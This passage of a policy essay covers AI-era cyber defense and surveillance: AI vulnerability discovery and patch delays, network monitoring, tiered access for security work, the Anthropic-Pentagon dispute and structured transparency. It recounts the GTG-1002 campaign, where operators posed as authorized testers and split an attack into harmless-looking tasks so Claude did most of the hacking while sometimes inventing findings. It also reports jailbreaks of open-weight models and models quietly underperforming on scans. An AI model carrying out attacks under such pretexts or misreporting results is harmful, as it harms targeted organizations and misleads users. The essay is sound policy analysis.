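Police drones could produce a similar record piece by piece. Since 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls, often before officers arrive. One drone films a much smaller area than Baltimore's planes did, and it can help officers avoid a dangerous mistake. Federal agencies have used larger drones to watch protests, including a Predator that Customs and Border Protection flew over Minneapolis in 2020. If a police department flew many drones all day, stored all the video and had AI follow people from one recording to the next, it could rebuild much of what the Richmond court prohibited,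 but it wouldn't need any of that video to protect a stadium from a drone.

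## Cyber defense by repairing software, watching networks and screening AI users

Cyber defenses, like drone defenses, differ in how much they record about bystanders. Repairing software requires looking at code, monitoring networks involves inspecting communications, and screening AI users means examining what individuals ask a model to do.

### Finding and repairing flaws

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read another customer's files. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the company's tool Codex Security reads a project's code, works out how someone might attack it and lists likely flaws. It then checks whether an attacker could reach each one, gathers evidence that the flaw is real, and drafts and tests a repair. A person decides whether to adopt the repair.

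When Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it withheld the model from the public and first shared it with a small group of defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, through a program called Project Glasswing. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model also flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in open-source software, which anyone may reuse and volunteers often maintain. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587, but rated only 1,094 high or critical.

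Repairs have come much more slowly than discoveries. In October, partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws and Anthropic another 5,500, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches (repairs sent to users). The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of open-source findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count.

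| What the count covers | Flaws | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers by May 22 | 530 | 75 | 14 percent |
| Flaws found by partners and Anthropic, as of October | About 134,500 | More than 9,300 | 7 percent |
| All findings on Anthropic's public list, November 2 | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6 percent |
| Flaws in 680 open-source projects, late November | 5,087 | 629 | 12 percent |

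The lowest figure is misleading because the public list includes findings that nobody has yet confirmed or sent to a maintainer. Anthropic also rarely updates the list. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marked as fixed. But even by the other counts, more than 85 percent of the flaws remain open.

Software repair is limited mainly by a shortage of people. Research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, cited by OpenAI, found that in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the code added in a year. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Others receive reports that waste their time. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner. OpenAI pays security experts to check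 both flaws and repairs before they reach maintainers, and a first five-day effort produced dozens of accepted repairs.

Companies that repair their own code move faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. OpenAI reports that people have marked more than 70,000 Codex Security findings as fixed. It also claims over 500,000 repairs identified by software, but this figure is weaker evidence because it depends on the software's judgment.

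In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier is suspicious of Anthropic's results and complains that the company withholds the details and asks for trust. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how dangerous the flaws are. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws it traced, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could also mean that the flaws were repaired before attackers could use them.

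### The delay before a repair protects anyone

A repair protects a computer only after someone installs it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a repair for the flaw that the malicious software WannaCry later exploited. WannaCry still spread in May through computers that nobody had updated, and it disrupted British hospitals.

AI makes this delay more dangerous. Open-source developers often publish a repair in their code before users receive the update, and the repair shows attackers where the flaw is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which a small group could easily afford.

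Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Suppose ten hostile groups are searching the same program, and each has a 1 percent chance per week of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is

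within 90 days: 1 − 0.99^(10 × 12.9) ≈ 73 percent

within 30 days: 1 − 0.99^(10 × 4.3) ≈ 35 percent

The shorter deadline helps only if it gets the flaw repaired sooner. If the maintainer misses the deadline, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted WannaCry, objects to a similar change at Google and warns that maintainers will "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic allows more time for systems that are hard to update, including critical infrastructure, but attacks on these systems could be among the most harmful.

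Searching a hospital's software for flaws does not require access to patient data, so repair gives a government almost no information about its citizens. But it creates two other kinds of power. A company that can update millions of machines can also install harmful software on them, voluntarily or under government pressure. Anyone who holds a list of unrepaired flaws also knows ways to break in. About 30,600 of the findings on Anthropic's list were still secret in November, and the real flaws among them would be very useful to an intelligence agency.

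### EINSTEIN and the contents of network traffic

Network monitoring is meant to catch attacks that get past the repairs. Since the early 2000s, the US government has used a system called EINSTEIN to watch traffic between federal civilian agencies and the internet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now runs it. The first version recorded which internet addresses communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. A second version, introduced in 2008, compares traffic with "signatures", patterns left by earlier attacks, and alerts analysts to matches. A third version, from 2013, can block matching traffic, including malicious emails.

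In January 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress, found large gaps in EINSTEIN. The system's signatures gave some protection against only 29 (6 percent) of the 489 known flaws that auditors selected in five common programs. EINSTEIN also did not look for departures from an agency's normal traffic, which might have revealed attacks that matched no signature. All 23 agencies in the audit sent at least some traffic through the detection sensors, but only five received the blocking service.

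The worst failure came in 2020, when Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds and used it to enter nine federal agencies. EINSTEIN had no signature for the attack and missed it for months. FireEye, a private security company, discovered it while investigating a break-in on its own network. EINSTEIN was then useful for measuring the damage, because CISA could search its stored records for agencies that had contacted the attackers' servers.

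Most small actors are less skilled than Russian intelligence officers and more likely to reuse known tools, so signatures should work better against them. AI may make signatures less effective by letting an amateur produce new code for each attack.

EINSTEIN holds much more information about people than a list of software flaws does. A person who applies for benefits online or emails a regulator about an employer's misconduct sends data past its sensors. Records from the first version, like the NSA's phone records, show who contacted whom, and the system can also use signatures to check what a message contains. Encryption hides the contents from sensors on the network, so defenders who want to inspect them must decrypt the traffic or install monitoring software on individual computers. That software can also record what employees do.

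Staff at a federal agency agree to monitoring when they log on to the network it is protecting, but applying the same method to the whole internet would affect people who had not agreed. In 2015, *The New York Times* and ProPublica published documents leaked by Snowden, which showed that Justice Department lawyers had secretly allowed the NSA to search internet traffic crossing the American border for signs of foreign hacking, without individual warrants. An agency that collects a hacker's traffic while the hacker is copying a clinic's files also collects the patients' records.

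### Checking who uses advanced AI

An AI company can try to stop an attack earlier by refusing to help with it. Deciding what to refuse is difficult because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. For example, both a security team and a thief may need to exploit a flaw to prove that it is real.

Anthropic therefore gives verified users more freedom. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access introduced in October. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malicious software and requires proof of identity. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test, and only organizations can apply. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each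 applicant for this level.

The company tested how much the levels matter with ten simulated attacks, which the model Claude Opus 5.5 tried five times each.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

An attacker with a stolen or fraudulent Red Team account would therefore gain a great deal. Anthropic keeps and monitors users' data to detect such misuse, though it has exempted some organizations from retention and planned a system that would let eligible companies store the data themselves.

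Blocks on security work also inconvenience honest defenders. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, who work for the security company Hacktron, write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that they can at least plan around a model that openly refuses such work. They complain more about models that quietly perform worse, because users cannot tell whether a scan found nothing because there was nothing to find or because the model's performance was reduced.

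### The GTG-1002 campaign

Companies check the identity of people who ask for advanced functions. For everyone else, they rely mainly on software that reviews conversations and passes suspicious ones to human investigators. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic's November 2025 report, describes the best-known case, a campaign by a group the company calls GTG-1002.

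In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code. It concluded with high confidence that a group backed by the Chinese state was using the tool against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm doing authorized tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made the important decisions, such as whether to start using a stolen password. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organizations and contacted the authorities.

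If this account is accurate, a company that runs an AI model can see one group attack many victims at once, which no single victim can. The evidence is also much better than the NSA's phone records, because the conversation log contained the attack itself and investigators did not have to infer a plot from someone's contacts. This reduces false positives, though an authorized test can look the same as an attack until someone checks with the company that supposedly ordered it.

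Outsiders have had to take much of the account on trust because Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would let other security teams look for the same attackers. Several researchers criticized the company for this. The report also gives no evidence about how many similar campaigns Anthropic missed. A few break-in attempts succeeded, so the monitoring limited the attack but did not prevent it. Claude was also less reliable than the 80 to 90 percent figure suggests, because it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secrets it had discovered.

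Above all, GTG-1002 was not a small actor, so a case Anthropic had reported in August 2025 is more relevant. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort victims, in an operation that would previously have needed a team. It targeted at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, before Anthropic banned the accounts.

A ban only keeps a user off one company's model, so the company must also decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025, when it banned a Canadian user over conversations about gun violence. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that staff had discussed contacting the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

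A lower threshold might have led to a police visit in that case, but it would also send the police to many people who were writing fiction or venting anger. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them each week, it would flag 80,000 people, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 330 full-time staff. If reviewers referred even 1 percent of those people to the police, the police would receive 800 mistaken reports a week.

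### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker can escape all of this screening by running an open-weight model and removing its built-in refusals, but the best closed models are still more capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matched each open model with an earlier closed model of similar ability and compared their release dates. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a Claude model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

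The research organization Epoch AI made a similar estimate for the newer GLM-5.3 in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which places the model six to seven months behind closed models. AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind can complete tasks about 40 percent as long as those the leading model can.

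Open models trail by less on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent open model. However, general ability is a poor guide to skill at cyberattacks. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 percent in a British and American cyber assessment, while leading US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

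Safeguards on open models provide little extra protection. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). After the model's wider release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance when it tested earlier open models.

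The title of Uren (2026), *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, sums up one response to this. That conclusion is too strong if the aim of screening AI users is to delay attackers, because a six-month restriction gives defenders six months to find and repair flaws with better tools than most attackers have. But Anthropic's open-source program had repaired only about one reported flaw in eight by late November, almost eight months after Mythos Preview appeared.

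### Tracking chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes extending the controls to hardware. The aim is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments restrict the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track every high-end AI chip, license its sale and inspect the sites that held it. The chips could report their location and stop working if moved without permission. Developers would guard their models' weights against theft, avoid publishing the most dangerous ones, and give hazardous functions only to verified customers.

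Chip tracking is well suited to preventing a rival from secretly training a leading model, which takes many thousands of chips in a large data center. A small actor needs far fewer, because it can download a model that someone else trained. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips, while a smaller open model runs on one. Suppose a registry covers five million chips and loses track of one in 1,000. The 5,000 missing chips would be too few to train a leading model, but enough for 625 servers with eight chips each.

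Most small actors could rent a server, so they would not need to smuggle anything. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attacks costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Rental companies could verify their customers, as DNA suppliers do, and refuse anonymous ones. This would be reasonable chokepoint monitoring, but a rental company can supply computing power without seeing what the customer does with it, whereas a DNA supplier must read a sequence to make it.

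A chip's location also doesn't show how it is being used, since the same server can run an attack or answer a hospital's billing questions. To tell the difference, someone would have to inspect the programs and prompts on rented machines, including machines rented by law firms, newspapers and political parties. As models become small enough to run on private computers, those would have to be inspected too. Each would need software that reports what its owner is running and that the owner cannot remove.

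Such a system would resemble Bostrom's freedom tag, but for computers. A government that could add a forbidden AI model to the list could add an encrypted messaging program just as easily. The system would still miss computers in countries that refused to take part, and internet attacks cross borders immediately. In a multipolar world, China would have to agree to the same limits on publishing models, even though its companies make many of the leading open ones.

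Chip tracking therefore does little against small actors unless it expands into monitoring private computing. A better argument for it is that it could lengthen the time before another developer publishes a model as capable as the best closed ones.

### The power of AI companies

Conversations with AI can be more revealing than phone records, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and political plans. A company that stores these conversations to look for hackers can also search them for other purposes, and others can demand access. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The obligation covered users who had nothing to do with the dispute and lasted until September.

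AI companies also decide who can defend themselves best. JPMorganChase was the only bank named among Project Glasswing's first members, so for a time it could examine its software with a tool that other banks lacked. The partner governments that OpenAI lists for its verified-access program are American allies, such as Japan, Germany and Australia. Because the US government helps vet applicants for Anthropic's highest level of access, a foreign electricity company may need Washington's approval to use that access to test its own grid. Other states' ability to secure themselves would then depend partly on US permission.

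Open-weight models reduce this dependence. A country can run one on its own machines, where no foreign company can read its questions or withdraw the service. Attackers get the same protection, but any rule that closes off open models to stop them would also remove an alternative for states and citizens who don't trust the providers.

There is still a good case for letting AI companies screen users for cyber attacks. They already process the requests, they can stop an attack across many targets, and the alternative might be a government agency that does the same work and can also arrest people. Users can also switch to a competitor, which nobody could do with the NSA's program. OpenAI argues that a few organizations should not control the best defensive tools, and has promised $1 billion in subsidized access. The subsidy would spread the tools more widely, but OpenAI would still choose who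 received them.

The case is strongest for narrow screening. Companies could require identity checks only for functions that carry out or closely support an attack, delete ordinary conversations quickly, and let an outside body examine their records of bans and police referrals. People they refuse could have a right to appeal. Currently, a hospital denied Defense Access cannot ask a court to review the company's decision, and a user whose conversation reaches the police may never learn why.

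Even with these limits, a government could use the records to monitor its opponents. A company that holds the records can refuse to hand them over, but this protects users only as long as the government cannot force the company to cooperate or ruin it for refusing.

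## The Anthropic-Pentagon dispute over AI for domestic surveillance

In 2026, the Trump administration put heavy pressure on Anthropic for refusing its terms for using the company's AI model, Claude. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

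### The contract and the deadline

The fullest record of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not detect or stop violations of these two limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered.

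In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or he might force the company to supply Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense.

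Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported lawful foreign intelligence work but warned that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He also called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition.

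Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon said it objected to a supplier having any say over its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to the company's limits. He also warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during combat. The government later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

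### The blacklisting and the two court rulings

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that supplied food to an army base from using Claude for its own bookkeeping. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

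The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued over each in a separate court. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other suppliers.

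The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader and covers manipulation of a system by "any person", as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the contract allowed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

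The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defense work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favor (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

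The blacklisting did not ruin Anthropic. The company went public on November 19 at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The next day, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's order. A smaller supplier, or one that depended on military sales, might not have been able to afford to refuse.

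### OpenAI's replacement contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the deal ruled out using them to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions about people. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud service with its own safety software and keep security-cleared staff involved. In an internal Anthropic memo that later leaked, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

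After public criticism, OpenAI announced stronger contract wording in early March that barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a further change to the contract.

If the Pentagon could accept this wording from OpenAI, it probably didn't reject Anthropic's terms because they banned domestic surveillance. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI's limits mostly restate the law and give the company no say over individual operations. But how much those limits prohibit then depends largely on the words "intentional" and "deliberate". An agency that bought a database to track foreigners could say it never meant to monitor the Americans it also found there.

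### What agencies can buy without a warrant

Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by mass surveillance. In *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology at Stanford University, observes that the public probably understands the term more broadly than federal regulations do. A ban might stop an agency from collecting data on citizens' behavior but let it analyze similar data bought from a company.

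The main Supreme Court decision on such records is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the cellphone case that judges weighed in the disputes over Remote ID and Baltimore's planes. In the 1970s, the Court had held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business, such as a bank or phone company. The FBI had no warrant when it obtained 12,898 location points, covering about four months, from the phone records of Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect. The Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for seven days or more of such records. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the records gave a detailed account of a person's life and that hardly anyone can avoid carrying a phone.

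Roberts called the decision narrow. It did not address security cameras, most other business records, or collection for foreign affairs or national security. It concerned records that the government had forced a phone company to hand over, but data brokers sell similar information, often gathered by phone apps, to anyone who pays. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for location data it bought, and the NSA has acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet activity. The Supreme Court has not decided whether such purchases are searches.

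A different law bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records directly to the government without legal process, but it generally does not stop brokers from selling them to the government. The House voted 219–199 in April 2024 to close this gap, but the bill never became law. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher who contributed to the Stanford collection, reports that Senator Ron Wyden introduced another bipartisan bill in 2026. Section 702, which covers messages collected from foreign targets, does not restrict these purchases.

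### The cost of reading a million people's records

Until recently, a shortage of staff limited what agencies could do with the data they bought. We can estimate how much AI has changed this by comparing analysts with an AI model at reading one year of records for each of a million people.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each person's file | 30,000 words | Hypothetical |
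| Human reading speed | 238 words a minute | Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies |
| Analyst's working year | 2,087 hours | Standard federal figure for calculating hourly pay |
| Analyst's salary | $100,000 | Approximate starting pay for a mid-level (GS-12) federal employee in Washington |
| Length in tokens, the units AI models read | 40,000 | Common rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token |
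| Model's report on each person | 400 tokens, or about 300 words | Hypothetical |
| Model's price | $5 per million tokens read, $25 per million written | Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 |

An analyst would need 126 minutes to read one file, so the comparison is

analysts: 1,000,000 × 2.1 hours = 2.1 million hours ≈ 1,000 working years ≈ $100 million

model: 1,000,000 × ($0.20 + $0.01) = $210,000

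The model is about 480 times cheaper than a human analyst. Longer files would raise both costs but barely change the ratio. Reading a file on each of the roughly 270 million American adults would take about 270,000 analysts working for a year, more than the 200,000 officials China sent to watch residents in Xinjiang. The model would read the same files for about $57 million.

These figures leave out the price of the data, the analysts' benefits and the work of checking the model's mistakes. Checking need not cost much. If the model flagged 1,000 people out of a million, one analyst could reread their files in about a year. In a search for attackers, nearly all of those people would be innocent because attackers are rare. A government looking for the organizers of a protest movement would have many more people to find and might tolerate some mistakes.

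Replacing a thousand analysts with a model also weakens a check on surveillance, because some analysts might refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist, as Edward Snowden did. Anthropic's contract limits partly replaced this check, because a supplier can object where a model may comply. But an agency could avoid the supplier by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Sorting personal records is much easier than hacking into a bank, so a model some months behind the leading ones would probably be good enough.

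### Who should set the limits

Amy Zegart, a political scientist who contributed to the Stanford collection, objects that nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the country defends itself. She compares the company to the maker of an F-35 component that demands a veto over how the aircraft fights. She considers talk of mass surveillance misleading because the Pentagon directs its intelligence work at foreigners and does not police the country, and because courts, procedures and oversight bodies already constrain it.

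This is a strong argument against letting a supplier make the final decision about a lawful operation. A company's values can change with its owners, and voters cannot remove its directors. A commander also needs to know in advance whether a tool will work. But Anthropic's terms applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could have bought another model without punishing the company. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. Langlotz similarly argues that companies should not set military strategy and that the government should not threaten a company's existence over its values.

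Zegart's reliance on existing law is less convincing. Legislators and judges wrote most of the rules when an agency could read only a small part of the data it held. A rule that lets an agency buy data on millions of people does little harm if nobody has the staff to examine it. With AI, the same rule lets the agency profile everyone in the database. Congress could change the rule, but until it does, "all lawful uses" permits the Pentagon to do anything the old rules don't forbid.

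The dispute provides little evidence for or against the necessity claim. Neither side argued that the Pentagon needed to monitor the American population to stop small attackers, and Anthropic had already agreed to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. The dispute is more relevant to the entrenchment claim because it shows who can remove each limit on AI surveillance.

| Limit | Who can remove it | Main weakness |
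|---|---|---|
| Constitutional ruling, such as *Carpenter* | The Supreme Court | May not cover data the government buys |
| Act of Congress | Congress, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto | Congress has not passed a general ban on buying the data |
| Agency policy | The executive branch | A new administration can rewrite it |
| Supplier's contract | The supplier and the agency together, or the agency alone by switching suppliers | The supplier may be unable to detect violations |
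| Refusals trained into a model | The developer, or anyone who can retrain the model | The agency can use another model |

Anthropic defended the contract limit, and the Pentagon switched to another supplier within days. OpenAI's limit is equally fragile, because the company and the Pentagon can amend their agreement again without asking Congress or telling the public. Contract limits can make surveillance slower and more embarrassing, but a government determined to entrench itself could get around them.

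### Whether securing AI moves power to the executive

A government might take control of AI for good security reasons and still gain power over its own citizens. In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay on AI policy, Leicht expects this to happen gradually. States have long taken control of powerful weapons, and he thinks they will not tolerate AI that lets private groups threaten them. He considers the risks real and some government control inevitable. But he worries that each incident will justify another restriction, and that some restrictions will remain after officials withdraw the rest.

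He argues that the government already has much of this control without a law. The administration stopped Anthropic from giving more organizations access through Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to delay a series of models. It also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which took the model off the market for a time. After that, he writes, no sensible developer would release a leading model without asking. An executive order on AI and cybersecurity gives the NSA a central role in deciding which models raise national security concerns, and lets the government see them before anyone else. Officials can then delay a model by taking longer to test it.

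Secrecy would then strengthen the agencies' position. Once they classify what they know about a model's dangers, they can argue that only they are qualified to oversee it, and outsiders cannot check that claim. Leicht also thinks AI differs from earlier technologies, such as the printing press, because a government could use AI to keep control of AI itself, for example by monitoring chips and competing developers.

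His argument is strongest for the most advanced models, which need large data centers and enormous investment. It is weaker for analyzing personal records, because cheaper models can already do that and the government needs no special control over AI to use them. Such control would give the executive a say over who else gets the best tools. If officials could read everyone's records while journalists, opposition parties and courts needed permission to use comparable AI, those officials would be harder to hold to account.

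The Anthropic case supports part of this account. The president acted the day after Anthropic refused, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. Neither he nor Hegseth waited for Congress or a court, and agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. Lin did not rule until six months later, but she ruled against the government. The executive could exclude Anthropic from military work but could not make it drop its limits, and the company kept its commercial customers.

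Leicht wants to spread authority over AI before the intelligence agencies gain more of it. He would keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers, and give independent evaluators enough skill and money to compete with the NSA. He admits none of this would stop a government determined to take control. He also wants Congress to pass even a modest law soon, because laws written after a shock tend to give the executive more power. His example is the Patriot Act, which the NSA later used to justify collecting the country's phone records.

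## Proposals for monitoring that no single authority controls

Anthropic's contract limits restrained the Pentagon only until it switched suppliers. Some writers propose building limits into the monitoring system itself, so that officials who wanted to misuse it would need keys or consent from people they do not control. These writers accept that stopping small attackers may require surveillance, but they doubt that surveillance must give those who run it unchecked power.

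### The five properties of structured transparency

Most of these proposals depend on structured transparency, which Bostrom also suggested as a safeguard for standby surveillance. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the extent to which a system enforces rules, set in advance, about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. For example, a secret ballot produces a count without showing how anyone voted, and a dog trained to smell explosives can show whether a bag contains them without revealing what else is in it.

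Ordinary institutions find this hard to do with data. Anyone who receives a copy of a record can reuse it for another purpose. Useful facts also come with private ones, as when a customer proves her age with a license that shows her address. An overseer can guard against misuse, but then the overseer has the data too and must also be watched. The court that supervised the NSA's phone-records program had the opposite problem, because it saw little of the system and had to trust the agency's description.

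Trask and colleagues divide the task into five properties and illustrate them with a letter. The last column applies them to a search of phone records.

| Property | What it guarantees | In a letter | In a phone-records search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process data they cannot read | The envelope | The agency searches records without seeing them |
| Output privacy | The result doesn't let the recipient work out the data behind it | Leaving out sensitive details | The answer exposes no other callers |
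| Input verification | The data come from a trusted source | The signature | The phone company vouches for the records |
| Output verification | The processing was correct | An unbroken wax seal | The agency ran only the search a court approved |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | A safe with a combination lock | Several bodies must agree to any new kind of search |

Privacy and verification usually conflict. An auditor, for example, normally has to read the accounts to check them. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can now provide much more of both.

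### How the techniques work

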